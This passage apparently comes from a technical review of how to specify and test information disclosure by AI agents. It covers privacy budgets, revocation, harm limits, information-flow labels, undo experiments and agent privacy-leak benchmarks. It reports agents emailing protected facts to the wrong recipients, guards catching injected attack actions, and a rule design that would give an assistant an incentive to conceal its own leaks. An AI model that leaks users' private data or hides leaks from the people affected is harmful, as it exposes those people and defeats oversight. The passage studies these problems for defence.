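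By default, a person has to approve every irreversible action. Metere warns that busy operators will approve everything without reading it, which can make the rule useless in practice. The proposed remedy is to verify packages of agent instructions in advance and ask a person only about actions that the verification didn't cover. This reduces the number of requests, but approving a package's ability to send email doesn't determine what the emails may contain.

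The assumption also fails for ordinary private messages. If a customer's balance isn't in $P$, the assistant can't tell even the customer, and if it is, the assistant may tell anyone. Replacing the ban with a penalty for each new fact in $D_t$ makes things worse, because once the customer has received the balance, the model counts it as known to everyone, and sending it to a stranger incurs no penalty. The rule works well for information that is dangerous in anyone's hands, but badly for information that some people ought to have.

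### A budget that only runs down

Some information escapes a little at a time, so a designer may want to limit the total. Differential privacy provides the best-developed way to do this. Let $M$ be a procedure that adds random noise to its answers, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible answers,

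$$P[M(x) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

When $\delta$ is 0, an answer can multiply an observer's odds about a person's record by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Suppose a company publishes noisy statistics about its customers' debts with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An observer who thought it 50 percent likely that a particular customer was in debt can become at most 52.5 percent sure.

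The composition rule describes what happens after many answers. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) gives two versions. Under *basic composition*, the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ simply add up. Ten answers at 0.1 have a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, and the observer can go from 50 to 73 percent. Fifty answers have a total of 5, which allows 99.3 percent. Under *advanced composition*, the total grows more slowly than the number of answers $k$, in return for a small extra $\delta'$. The standard bound is

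$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

| Answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Basic total | Advanced total, $\delta' = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

The advanced bound is looser for ten answers and much tighter for a thousand. For a hundred answers, neither bound is very reassuring, since even the smaller total of 6.3 allows the odds to grow more than 500-fold.

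An assistant doesn't know in advance how many questions people will ask. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for this. A *filter* stops the process before it exceeds a preset privacy budget, and an *odometer* reports the privacy lost so far. *DDUO* (2021) notes that with basic composition, choosing the noise level as you go does not loosen the bound on privacy loss. With advanced composition, an odometer's bound is sometimes slightly looser, and the 2016 paper proves that this is unavoidable. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) requires an odometer's bound to hold at all times with high probability, which is useful because an outsider can stop asking at any moment.

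In a world model, the budget is a number that no action can increase. The model needs a separate budget for each protected person or document, and must count together the answers given to observers who might pool them. If operators refill the budget every month, it will understate what has been disclosed, because an observer with perfect recall can combine January's answers with February's.

Two recent designs apply budgets to AI agents. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a ledger that deducts what each answer could reveal about a private document, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, and a budget of 4 nats caps the chance of guessing it at 0.34. Budgets add across answers, so the usual information-theoretic calculation raises the cap to about 0.63 for two such answers and 0.89 for three. *PlanTwin* (2026) uses a simpler rule that weights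 each data field by how easily it could identify someone and blocks further release about an object once the total would pass a threshold. The paper presents this as a practical rule, not a full information-theoretic guarantee.

Counting information makes sense for a long random code, but a short secret can do more damage than a long one. Whether a customer is in debt is a yes-or-no fact worth at most 0.69 nats, so a budget of 4 nats would allow its full disclosure. Well-chosen weights in PlanTwin can correct for this. A limit on the total may also come too late. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured leaks through the behaviour of groups of AI agents and found that they disclosed an average of 0.02 protected values per run after one turn and 0.32 after twenty. Sixty percent of the disclosures happened between the first and third turns, which suggests that a limit on each answer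 matters at least as much as a limit on the total.

A limit on persuasion can prevent an assistant from fully correcting a false belief it caused. Suppose the specification lets an assistant move a customer's log-odds by a total distance of at most 3. Moving the customer's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 uses $\ln 6$, or 1.79, of that total. Moving it back would take another 1.79, so an assistant that misled the customer this way could not fully correct the error.

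Even for statistics, a privacy budget depends on someone choosing a sensible $\varepsilon$ and describing it honestly. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies use differential privacy, but NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever be re-identified. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge such promises.

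### Leaks that somebody can revoke in time

If a leaked password stops working by the evening, the company may be willing to tolerate the leak. The corresponding specification is

$$\Box\big(\mathrm{leaked}(c) \to \Diamond_{\leq \Delta}\, \Box\, \mathrm{useless}(c)\big)$$

which requires every leaked item $c$ to become useless within time $\Delta$ and to stay useless. The world model has to record what has leaked and what each item gives access to, but not what anyone believes.

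The access a leak provides matters because one leak can cause another. Suppose an attacker gets an employee's password at nine, uses it to download the customer file at ten, and is locked out when the company replaces the password at noon. The password leak is undone within a one-day limit, but the leak of the customer file is permanent. A rule that sets such a limit therefore has to cover everything the attacker could reach before the password was replaced.

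The time limit also starts when the leak happens, and the company may not find out for months. It can replace passwords on a schedule instead of waiting for evidence of a leak, but this doesn't help if it emails the new password to a mailbox the attacker can read. Secure messaging has the same problem, because two people whose keys have leaked must agree on new ones over a network the attacker controls.

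Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt (2016), in *On Post-Compromise Security*, gave the first formal definitions of *post-compromise security*. A protocol between Alice and Bob has this property if Alice has a security guarantee about her communication with Bob even after an attacker has obtained Bob's secrets. An attacker with all of Bob's secrets can perform every computation that Bob can, and Garratt (2018), in *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security*, proves that the guarantee is impossible for a protocol that remembers nothing from one session to the next.

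The way out is for Alice and Bob to keep a shared secret $s$ and change it in every session. They also create a fresh secret $\sigma$ each time, using a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each of them sends a public value computed from a private random number, and each can then compute $\sigma$, but an eavesdropper can't. They feed both secrets into a key derivation function, which turns its inputs into keys:

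$$k = \mathrm{KDF}(\sigma, s_{\text{old}}, 0), \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{KDF}(\sigma, s_{\text{old}}, 1)$$

The key $k$ protects the session, and $s_{\text{new}}$ replaces $s_{\text{old}}$. An attacker who copied everything Bob had knows $s_{\text{old}}$. If Alice and Bob then complete one session without interference, the attacker can't compute $s_{\text{new}}$ because they don't know that session's $\sigma$. From then on, the attacker still has $s_{\text{old}}$ and Bob's long-term key, but these are not enough to impersonate him.

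Garratt's proofs assume that at least one session after the theft is free of the attacker's interference, and that in this session the attacker does not have both a participant's long-term key and the random numbers that participant used. They also assume that the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard and that the key derivation function behaves like a random function. Proofs of this kind rarely cover faulty implementations or attacks that read secrets from a device's physical behaviour.

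If the attacker contacts Alice first, posing as Bob, Alice's secret advances in step with the attacker's and the real Bob is locked out. The lockout may alert Bob, and the attacker can avoid it only by staying between him and Alice indefinitely. Lost messages can cause a similar failure. Garratt proves that no protocol with a single round of messages can both recover from a theft and guarantee that temporary network interference won't permanently cut Alice and Bob off from each other. A three-message version avoids this by having Alice replace her secret only when she can be confident that Bob can compute the new one.

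Recovery is easier if the attacker could use the key for a while but never copied it. An AI agent with access to a company's signing service would be in this position. The attacker could still collect signatures in advance and use them after losing access. Garratt proposes requiring each signature to cover a fresh random number from the other party, which makes stored signatures useless.

Recovery times differ between protocols. *How fast do you heal*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, compares them by the number of messages exposed before the channel is secure again, so a specification in hours also needs an assumption about how often people write. Deployed systems may also fall short. *Post-Compromise Security with Application-Level Key-Controls* (2025) reports new attacks on the post-compromise security of a key procedure used in 5G networks, along with patches.

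Post-compromise security protects later messages but not those the attacker has already read. Revoking a disclosure depends on whether somebody can change the disclosed fact, which is possible for a password but not for a date of birth. A software publisher can fix a published flaw, although users who don't install the fix remain exposed. Nobody controls the genetic sequence of a pathogen. A vaccine might eventually make the sequence less dangerous, but probably not within any $\Delta$ that a designer would accept, and a general method for making pathogens could still be used to make others.

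Revocation mostly fails for persuasion too, because nobody can cancel a belief the way they can cancel a credential. A company can sometimes reverse what the belief led to, such as a contract, but not a vote. If a customer signs up for a bad plan, a two-week right to withdraw makes the contract reversible even if the customer still likes the plan.

### A limit on the probability of harm

The rules so far treat the spread of information as the problem. A specification could instead limit the damage:

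$$\max_{P \in m} P(\text{the system's disclosure harms someone}) \leq p$$

The maximum covers every probability distribution that the world model $m$ allows. The rule needs a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues point to the one in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). It gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned and adds a *default utility*, roughly what the person could normally expect. An action harms the person if the outcome is worse than the default and taking this action instead of some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one.

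Suppose the outsider uses the customer file to defraud a customer, whose utility falls from 1 to 0.4. If the default utility is 1, sending the file harmed the customer. If the outsider reads the file and does nothing with it, the customer's utility stays at 1 and sending the file did no harm, even though the outsider now knows what it contains. Anyone who thinks the customer was still wronged has to include privacy in the utility.

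The definition handles well the common excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a second criminal had bought the same details elsewhere and would have defrauded the customer a day later. The customer would have been no better off without the assistant's leak, so by a simple test of what would have happened otherwise, the leak did no harm. Beckers and colleagues' definition of causation lets us hold fixed the fact that the second fraud never took place. With that fixed, the customer would not have been defrauded if the assistant had not sent the file, so the leak did cause harm.

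Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the amount of harm by comparing an action with a default action $\bar{a}$. With $U_a$ for the person's utility after action $a$, the expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big]$$

In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Eighty percent survive with either treatment, but the second kills some patients who would have lived untreated (10 percent of all patients), while the first kills nobody. Disclosures can have the same structure. Telling a software company privately about a flaw may protect some users and leave the rest as they were, while publishing the details may protect more users but help attackers harm the others. Even if both policies produced the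 same number of victims, a limit on harm could allow the private report and forbid publication.

The weak point of these specifications is the probability of misuse. If the world model allows any reader to do anything, the worst-case probability of harm is close to 1 for almost every disclosure. If it includes a precise figure for how many readers of a pathogen's sequence would misuse that sequence, the guarantee is only as reliable as the figure, which nobody can measure in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues write that putting the definition into a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

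When many people are at risk, adding up each person's expected harm can give counterintuitive answers, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern show in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain deaths of 8,000. Each person's risk may also be identical in the two cases, so a limit on individual risk would not distinguish between them. A specification for hazardous knowledge probably needs a separate limit on the risk of catastrophe.

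### Which rules suit which effects

| Rule | Leaked secret | Published hazard | Persuasion | Lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of secrets | Good, if the list is complete | Misses unforeseen hazards | Misses it | Misses it |
| Every release is public | Safe, but blocks private replies | Good | Misses it | Misses it |
| Disclosure budget | Good for gradual leaks | Poor, since a short idea may be enough | Charges for corrections | Misses it |
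| Revocation in time | Good for passwords and keys | Only if someone can fix the target | Only for acts that can be cancelled | Misses it |
| Limit on harm | Good, if misuse is predictable | Right aim, uncertain numbers | Good, if the person loses by it | Only if the loss of trust is unjustified |

Treating every release as public seems the best rule for hazardous knowledge. The rule's main defect hardly matters there, because no private recipient has a claim to a pathogen's sequence as a customer does to their account balance. Revocation works for a leaked credential, but a date of birth cannot be changed, so it needs a rule that prevents its release.

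The first four rules are of little use for persuasion, for which belief recoverability or a limit on harm is more promising. A rule against losing trust would again give the assistant an incentive to conceal leaks, because customers who hear about a leak are right to trust the assistant less.

### When silence does the damage

An assistant that never sends anything satisfies the first four rules. It also satisfies the limit on harm if the model measures harm against doing nothing. Yet withholding a warning can do irreversible harm. If the assistant knows that the customer file has leaked and doesn't tell the customers, some of them may lose savings they could have protected, and telling them later won't bring the money back.

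Beckers and colleagues' definition can count this as harm, because its default is a level of utility and not a particular action. In one of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. It is designed on the assumption that a driver needs ten seconds to react, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting the driver, Bob, who is injured. If the model contains only two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing, then steering into the fence harmed Bob but the alternative was worse. If the model also contains the action of alerting him, and Bob is right that he could have avoided both collisions, the car did what they call *strict* harm. Likewise, a verifier cannot detect a missing warning if the only actions in its model are sending the file and not sending it.

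Someone still has to choose the default. In another example, a diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would have found, and the hospital compares it with what the best available policy would have achieved. Beckers and colleagues treat such disputes as disagreements about the default. They also don't count every failure to help as a harm. A waiter who depends on tips can reasonably expect one, but a friend can't usually expect a free set of golf clubs. By the same reasoning, the company owes its customers a warning about its own leak, but not advice about a good investment.

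A specification can state the duty to warn directly. For each affected person $i$,

$$\Box\big(\mathrm{leaked}_i \to \Diamond_{\leq \Delta}\, K_i\, \mathrm{leaked}_i\big)$$

so that anyone whose data leaks knows about it within time $\Delta$. Here the cautious assumption about observers is the reverse of the one for secrets. For a secret, the model should assume that everybody has read what the assistant sent. For a warning, it should assume that nobody has read it until they respond. A model that treats every release as known to everyone would count a warning in a spam folder as delivered.

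The two duties can conflict. Warning laboratories that a particular sequence is dangerous identifies that sequence to them and to anyone who overhears. A warning can sometimes leave out the hazardous details, as when a supplier asks customers to destroy a batch but doesn't explain why. When people need those details to protect themselves, someone has to choose between two risks of irreversible harm.

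### Who decides, and how labels carry out the decision

Every rule in the table depends on a choice that mathematics can't determine, such as who may know a fact, how much weight a data field gets or what utility counts as normal. For the customer file, the law, the company and the customers can settle most of these questions, but hazardous knowledge has no obvious owner. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society's risk criteria should ideally come from "collective deliberation". That would take much longer than an assistant takes to answer an email, so the decisions have to be in a form that software can apply.

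*Information-flow control* does this by attaching labels to data and updating them as the data moves. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes labels that record who may observe the data and which sources have influenced it. Reading data adds its restrictions to the program's current label, and the program can write only where that label permits. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why permission to read isn't enough. An agent that deploys software has a good reason to read a secret access key, so ordinary access control lets it. A label can also require that the key go only to the deployment service.

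When an agent combines data, it has to combine the labels too. Metere's scheme takes the stricter secrecy level and keeps only the release permissions that both labels share. If customer A and the staff may see one file, and customer B and the staff may see another, only the staff may see the combined data. *SPA* (2026) describes FIDES, a system that keeps such a label for everything the agent's planner has seen and checks each tool call against it. An assistant that had read both files couldn't email either customer, even about that customer's own balance.

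This problem is called *label explosion*. Nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced which part of a language model's output, so the output has to carry the restrictions of everything the model read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing hard labels with estimates of how much information an output contains about each input, which would bring labels closer to a disclosure budget. Another approach keeps restricted data away from the model that plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how FIDES and CaMeL prevent untrusted data from reaching the planner, so that the planner's label stays permissive. A company could also give the assistant a fresh context for each customer.

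Labels record permissions, not consequences, so they work well for customer data but poorly for hazardous knowledge. If an agent assembles a dangerous method from fifty published papers, the result is labelled public because every input is public. Preventing this requires judging the output itself.

Labels can also block a warning. After a leak, the list of affected customers may carry a staff-only label, and an assistant that obeys it can't contact anyone on the list. If the company labels each row separately and decides in advance that customers may receive their own rows, the assistant can send the warnings without waiting for approval. Information about a hazard to strangers can rarely be divided this way, so the company needs a named person who can authorise its release before the warning deadline.

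## Experiments with artificial agents

Most experiments on undoing an AI system's actions use files, databases or simulated robots, and include no person who observes the actions. Klassen and colleagues' kitchen simulation is an exception, because the robot's reward depends on what a person has seen.

### A kitchen shared with someone who can't see everything

The kitchen is a small grid with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a human comes in to fetch something. The robot sees everything. The human can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't see what the robot does. Each loses 1 point for every action, so both do best by finishing quickly.

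When the robot leaves, it receives an extra reward of

$$\alpha \cdot \mathbb{E}[V(h,s)]$$

This is the term described earlier, but without the cap at the starting value. $V(h,s)$ is the total reward the human can expect. The weight $\alpha$ is 4.01, so one step lost by the human counts slightly more than four steps lost by the robot.

Klassen and colleagues trained the robot with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and compared it with two others. One received only its own task reward, and the other also received the extra reward, but with $V$ calculated as if the human could see everything.

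In scenarios A, B and C, the cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the cupboard on the right. The robot needs both and can put them back in either cupboard. The human wants either the utensils or the dishes, and expects to find them where they were. The robot doesn't know which the human wants, and treats the two as equally likely.

- The robot with only a task reward leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. In A, the human wants the dishes, looks on the right, and needs 7 extra steps to find them. In B, the human wants the utensils, which are in their usual place. In C, the human wants the dishes but only ever checks one cupboard, and so never finishes.
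- The robot that assumes the human sees everything leaves it all on the right, where a human who could see it would reach it sooner. This costs the human one step in B.
- Klassen and colleagues' robot spends 4 extra steps putting each item back where it came from.

In D, the floor is wet, and the human can tell only from a sign. A robot that takes the shortest path knocks the sign over, and the human slips and loses 10 points. Klassen and colleagues' robot walks around the sign, giving up 2 points. In E, the right-hand cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the human sees the food but not that it has expired, and loses 3 points for the time spent on it and another 5 by getting sick. Their robot closes the door.

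| Robot's reward | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the human's prospects, given what they can see | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own task only | −7 | 0 | never finishes | −10 | −8 |
| Includes the human's prospects, assuming they see everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

The numbers are the extra penalty for the human. Scenarios D and E are the most informative because the robots in the first and last rows give the human's welfare the same weight and differ only in their model of what the human sees, so this difference must account for the fall and the illness. The last robot has zeros in A and C only because it happened to leave the dishes where the human expected them.

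The good results also depend on how heavily the method weights the human's losses against the robot's. In A to C, the robot expects the human to want the dishes half the time, so leaving everything in the corner adds an average of 3.5 steps for the human, while putting things back takes the robot 4 steps. With a weight below about 1.14, the robot would have earned more reward by leaving the dishes in the wrong cupboard.

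Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible policies by hand and computed the relevant values from them, so the robot never had to work out what the human wanted or how they would act. They suggest that a system might one day learn this from people's behaviour. The robot has no representation of the human's belief that the floor is dry. That belief shows up only in where the scripted human walks, so the robot can't detect a change in belief that leaves the script the same. C is mildly encouraging on this point. The robot wrongly expected the human to search both cupboards but still caused no harm, because putting everything back works whether or not the human searches both.

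Scenario E is less reassuring than its score because the robot prevents the illness by keeping the human from learning something true. The robot has no action for telling the human that the food has expired, so hiding the food may well be the best it can do. But if warning the human and closing the door led to the same outcome, the reward would be the same for both, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer informing people.

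### Undo without an audience

The kitchen robot avoids harm and never has to reverse any. Evidence about undoing actions comes from work on files and physical states. Of this work, Waghmare and Sufi's comes closest to including observers, because the five-level scale described earlier accounts for disclosure. They applied it to 536 tools on 20 servers that AI agents can connect to.

| Class | What puts a tool in it | Tools | Suggested rule |
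|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | It changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider saw the change | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask each time |
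| R4, irreversible | It discloses something, or destroys something for good | 115 | Never act alone |

More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. Waghmare and Sufi produced these draft labels with AI assistance, so the counts show how the scale sorts tools, not how often agents take irreversible actions.

In the replay described earlier, the guard, which treats web requests as possible disclosures, caught all 29 attack actions, while a simpler rule based on reads and writes caught 18. All 11 extra catches came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where the guard caught 14 of 14 and the simpler rule caught 3. Over all the harmless runs, the guard asked for approval only about half a percent more often than the simpler rule. But in the 21 harmless Slack runs it asked 47 times instead of 34, or 38 percent more, while in another group of office tasks it asked slightly less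 often. A company whose agent mostly passes messages should expect an increase closer to the Slack figure.

Waghmare and Sufi left out of the comparison 18 other runs in which the attack succeeded but they couldn't attribute it to a particular action. They state that the evidence doesn't show that the labels are accurate or that the guard reduces harm in practice.

They also tested whether undo commands work, and found a problem unrelated to secrecy. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work in every case. A merge kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped for a decision if they were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created restored exactly the original state, which is a perfect undo when measured by distance from that state, but it also destroyed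 a row that somebody had added in the meantime.

All of these tests ran on private local data, and Waghmare and Sufi say the design excluded external observation. The requirement about outsiders therefore held automatically, so their recovery tests never checked the part of their definition that matters most for leaks.

The experiments by Zhai and colleagues do include messages to other people. Their agent carries out tasks such as planning an event, and halfway through, the user changes a requirement so that it conflicts with something the agent has already done, for example by asking for an outdoor barbecue instead of an indoor dinner. The agent finds the earliest conflicting action, compensates for it and continues from there. Over 1,008 runs, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17 and discarded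 11.41 steps per run. An agent told about the change from the start scored 3.79.

The tools are simulated, though, and a language model grades the results by inspecting the agent's report and outputs such as email bodies and bookings. Nobody receives the emails, so the score wouldn't fall if a guest read about the indoor dinner, missed the correction and went to the wrong place. The experiment shows that an agent can repair its records and send suitable corrections with little effort, but it doesn't measure whether the corrections work.

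Work on rollback in reinforcement learning has less to do with observers. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) count an action as reversible if the agent tends to come back to the same state within a set number of steps. They also return the agent to its previous state if a step turns out much worse than expected. The method reduced falls from 2.2 to 0.004 per episode in a grid world with a cliff, and illegal pick-ups and drop-offs from 110 to 0.07 per episode in a simulated taxi.

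Nearly all of the improvement came from the undo. With only the reversibility estimate, the agent did slightly worse than an ordinary one in both worlds. The taxi agent used its undo about 111 times per episode, roughly as often as the ordinary agent made an illegal move, so it seems to have kept making the mistakes and taking them back. That is harmless on an empty grid, but if each mistake had been an email to a stranger, strangers would have received about as many emails as they would have from the ordinary agent.

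Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, test agents when no such undo exists. They built simulated robot tasks with a setting, from 0 to 1, that controls how irreversible a mistake is, and paired them with versions that look the same but allow recovery. In one task, a robot arm pushes objects near the edge of a table. As the setting increased, the share of runs in which an object ended up permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for agents that had to learn without resets. With a shelf just below the edge to catch the objects, the share stayed at 0, even though objects left the table equally often. This comparison is good evidence that irreversibility, rather than task difficulty, caused the failures.

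They also found that predicting an irreversible outcome and preventing one are different abilities. In another table-top test, with the dial at 0.8, a learned monitor ranked doomed states above safe ones about 98 percent of the time. But the arm couldn't get in front of an object that was already sliding, and 95 percent of the runs failed with or without the monitor. Similarly, an assistant that recognises a leak only after sending the email can't prevent it.

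Shaik and Venkataraman test whether a state is recoverable by saving the whole simulation, trying routines for returning to the start, and then reloading the saved copy. Their five kinds of irreversibility are objects that fall out of reach, motors that burn out, items dropped between two robots, materials that scatter or deform, and steps done in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before filling it. None of these involves a change in what someone knows. The method would also need care if someone added a bystander, because reloading the saved copy would erase the bystander's memory.

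None of these tests of undo includes an observer who remembers. The kitchen has a human who remembers where things were, but it has no undo.

### Planners that hide something from a watcher

Shi and colleagues designed their planners for opacity against an observer who forgets nothing. In their 2024 experiment, a robot moves around a six-by-six grid for ten steps, collecting a reward whenever it is at a goal. Four sensors cover different areas, and each detects the robot nine times out of ten when it is in range. The observer sees the sensor readings and knows the robot's policy. The robot has to collect a reward of at least 0.3 on average while leaving the observer as unsure as possible about a secret.

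When the secret was whether the robot ended in one of several marked cells, the planner reached a conditional entropy of 0.930 bits out of a possible 1 and earned 0.328. At that entropy, the observer's best guess is wrong between 34 and 47 percent of the time. The robot kept the observer uncertain by wandering between sensor areas, which reduced what it could earn. Shi and colleagues also ran a standard method that rewards random behaviour. With that method, the conditional entropy stayed below 0.4 bits, so the observer's best guess is wrong at most a fifth of the time, and at the higher settings the robot also missed the earnings target. Random behaviour therefore seems to hide a secret poorly from an observer who knows how the robot acts.

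The planner did much worse when the secret was which of the four corners the robot had started from. The observer began with 2 bits of uncertainty and still had 0.329 bits under the best policy, so the readings revealed more than 80 percent of the secret. An observer can name the right corner at least 83 percent of the time. The sensors are sensitive and each corner produces different readings, so no policy could hide much. This result matters for a company assistant because a planner can maximise secrecy and still leak almost everything if the observer's view of the system is good enough.

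The 2025 paper by Shi and colleagues adds that a system can need memory to keep information secret. In the two-sensor example described earlier, the agent waits exactly once, so it has to act differently the second time it is in the same state. For an agent that can't remember whether it has already waited, the paper's formula gives a maximum of about 0.41 bits, compared with 0.50 for one that can.

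In all these examples, the designers specify the observer's sensors and knowledge in advance, so the results can't show that anyone has described real observers correctly.

### How often agents disclose private data

Benchmarks of language-model agents use more realistic settings but do not provide proofs. Most rely on *contextual integrity*, the idea that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its context. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

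In the most thorough recent test, *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 936 office tasks involving 11 applications, such as email, documents and calendars. Each task lists protected facts, the people who shouldn't receive them, and other information that is enough to do the job. In one case, a recruiter asks an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager about a candidate. The agent finds a background-check record along the way and includes it in the update.

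In a single run, the share of tasks in which agents leaked protected information ranged from 32.5 percent (Claude Opus 5 with the Claude Code software) to 94.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash with Google's agent kit). The same model's rate could differ by more than 10 percentage points between software frameworks. Agents leaked data that looks sensitive much less often. On average, they leaked credit-card information 17.1 percent of the time and social security numbers 29.4 percent, compared with 76.5 percent for booking details and 84.7 percent for personal preferences.

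Running each task five times raised the leak rate by only 4 to 19 points. If the best agent had an independent 32.5 percent chance of leaking on every run, about 86 percent of tasks would leak at least once in five runs, a rise of more than 50 points. The agent must therefore leak nearly every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others. This helps testers somewhat, because predictable failures are easier to find and fix. But even the best agent leaked on some tasks that had looked safe on the first run, and a single leak is enough to disclose the information.

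These figures don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions to make oversharing more likely, for instance by asking for a briefing that stands on its own. They excluded instructions that ask for the protected facts. Language models also wrote and checked the lists of protected facts. For the check, a model played three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the lists kept only the facts on which all three agreed. Requiring all three to agree makes the lists conservative, but the same model played each person, so they may share its blind spots.

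Other benchmarks give different rates because they count different things. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), an earlier test of web agents called AgentDAM counts any use of sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it, so an assistant that tells a customer their own balance could be counted as leaking it. *CI-Work* (2026), which looks at communication within and between companies, found violation rates from 15.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 percent for Grok-3, both now old models. It also found that models that conveyed more of the necessary information tended to leak more, with a correlation of about 0.4, and that agents leaked more to superiors than to subordinates.

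That correlation suggests that some of any improvement on such a benchmark would come from agents telling people less. A disclosure test should therefore always report how much of the task the agent completed, for the same reason that a specification needs a duty to warn.

### From a test result to a guarantee

A benchmark can disprove a guarantee with one example. If an agent emails a background check to a hiring manager who shouldn't see it, the claim that the agent never sends protected facts to the wrong people is false.

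A test that finds no leaks proves much less. If an agent completed all 936 tasks without a leak, the usual statistical bound, at 95 percent confidence, would put its true leak rate below about 0.32 percent. An assistant that handles a thousand such tasks a day could still leak about three times a day. The bound also holds only if real tasks resemble the test tasks, and attackers will deliberately create ones that don't. Checking runs one at a time also misses what a recipient could infer from the pattern across many runs, as in the thank-you email example.

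Tests might be more useful for checking the world model that a proof relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula needs a bound on how often the model is wrong, which one could try to estimate by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. This could mislead, because the comparison uses the model's own description of the state. If that description covers only mailboxes, the model will predict every deletion correctly and its measured error will be 0, however many people have read the emails. Waghmare and Sufi had a mild form of this problem. Their software passed all 738 checks of its classification rules, but they point out that they had derived the expected answers from the same rules.

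A better test needs evidence from outside the model that could show it is wrong. In the kitchen experiments, this evidence comes from the human, who acts after the robot has left and whose losses show what they did or didn't know. Combining that with the paired design of Shaik and Venkataraman would give a direct test of a leak. In both runs, the assistant sends the customer file and then deletes it. In the first, it deletes the file before a simulated outsider can read it, and in the second, after the outsider has read it. The experimenter then gives the outsider a task that is easier for someone who knows the debts. If the outsider does better in the second run and the world model treats the two runs as ending in the same state, the model is wrong about reversibility.

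An experiment could use a language model as the outsider at little expense, but the results would be misleading if the undo action can change the model's memory. Deleting text from a model's context erases its memory of that text, but a person who has read an email can still remember it after it is deleted.

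## Experiments with people: correction, persuasion and broken trust

We can conclude without an experiment that honest messages won't make an outsider forget a customer's debt, but whether people recover from persuasion or regain lost trust is an empirical question. Belief recoverability requires a correction to work for every possible response a person might have, so a modeller has to find out what those responses are. Psychologists have told volunteers false things and then retracted them, and have cheated people in games played for money and then tried to win back their trust. More recently, researchers have had AI systems argue with people and questioned the same people again months later.

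### What remains after a correction

Experimenters who tell people something false and then correct it can compare belief after the correction with belief just before it, which gives the *correction effect*. They can also compare it with the belief of people who never heard the falsehood, which gives the *persistence* of the misinformation. Persistence is the measure of whether the correction restored belief to what it would have been without the falsehood. If a falsehood raises belief by 40 points and the correction lowers it by 30, the correction worked, but 10 points persist.

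Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, report that only 28 percent of the experiments they had collected measured both the effect of the correction and the persistence of the falsehood's influence after it. Another 45 percent measured only the correction effect, and 27 percent only persistence. For most of these experiments, then, nobody can calculate what share of the falsehood's influence the correction removed.

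Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a rough idea of how much of a falsehood's effect survives correction. *Debunking* (2017), by Chan and others, covers 6,878 people and states effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. Hearing the falsehood had an effect of 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, and correcting it had an effect of 1.1 to 1.3. The effect that persisted after correction was 0.75 to 1.06, about a third of the original. Subtracting the correction effect from the original effect instead suggests that more than half survived. The two estimates probably differ because different experiments contributed to each average.

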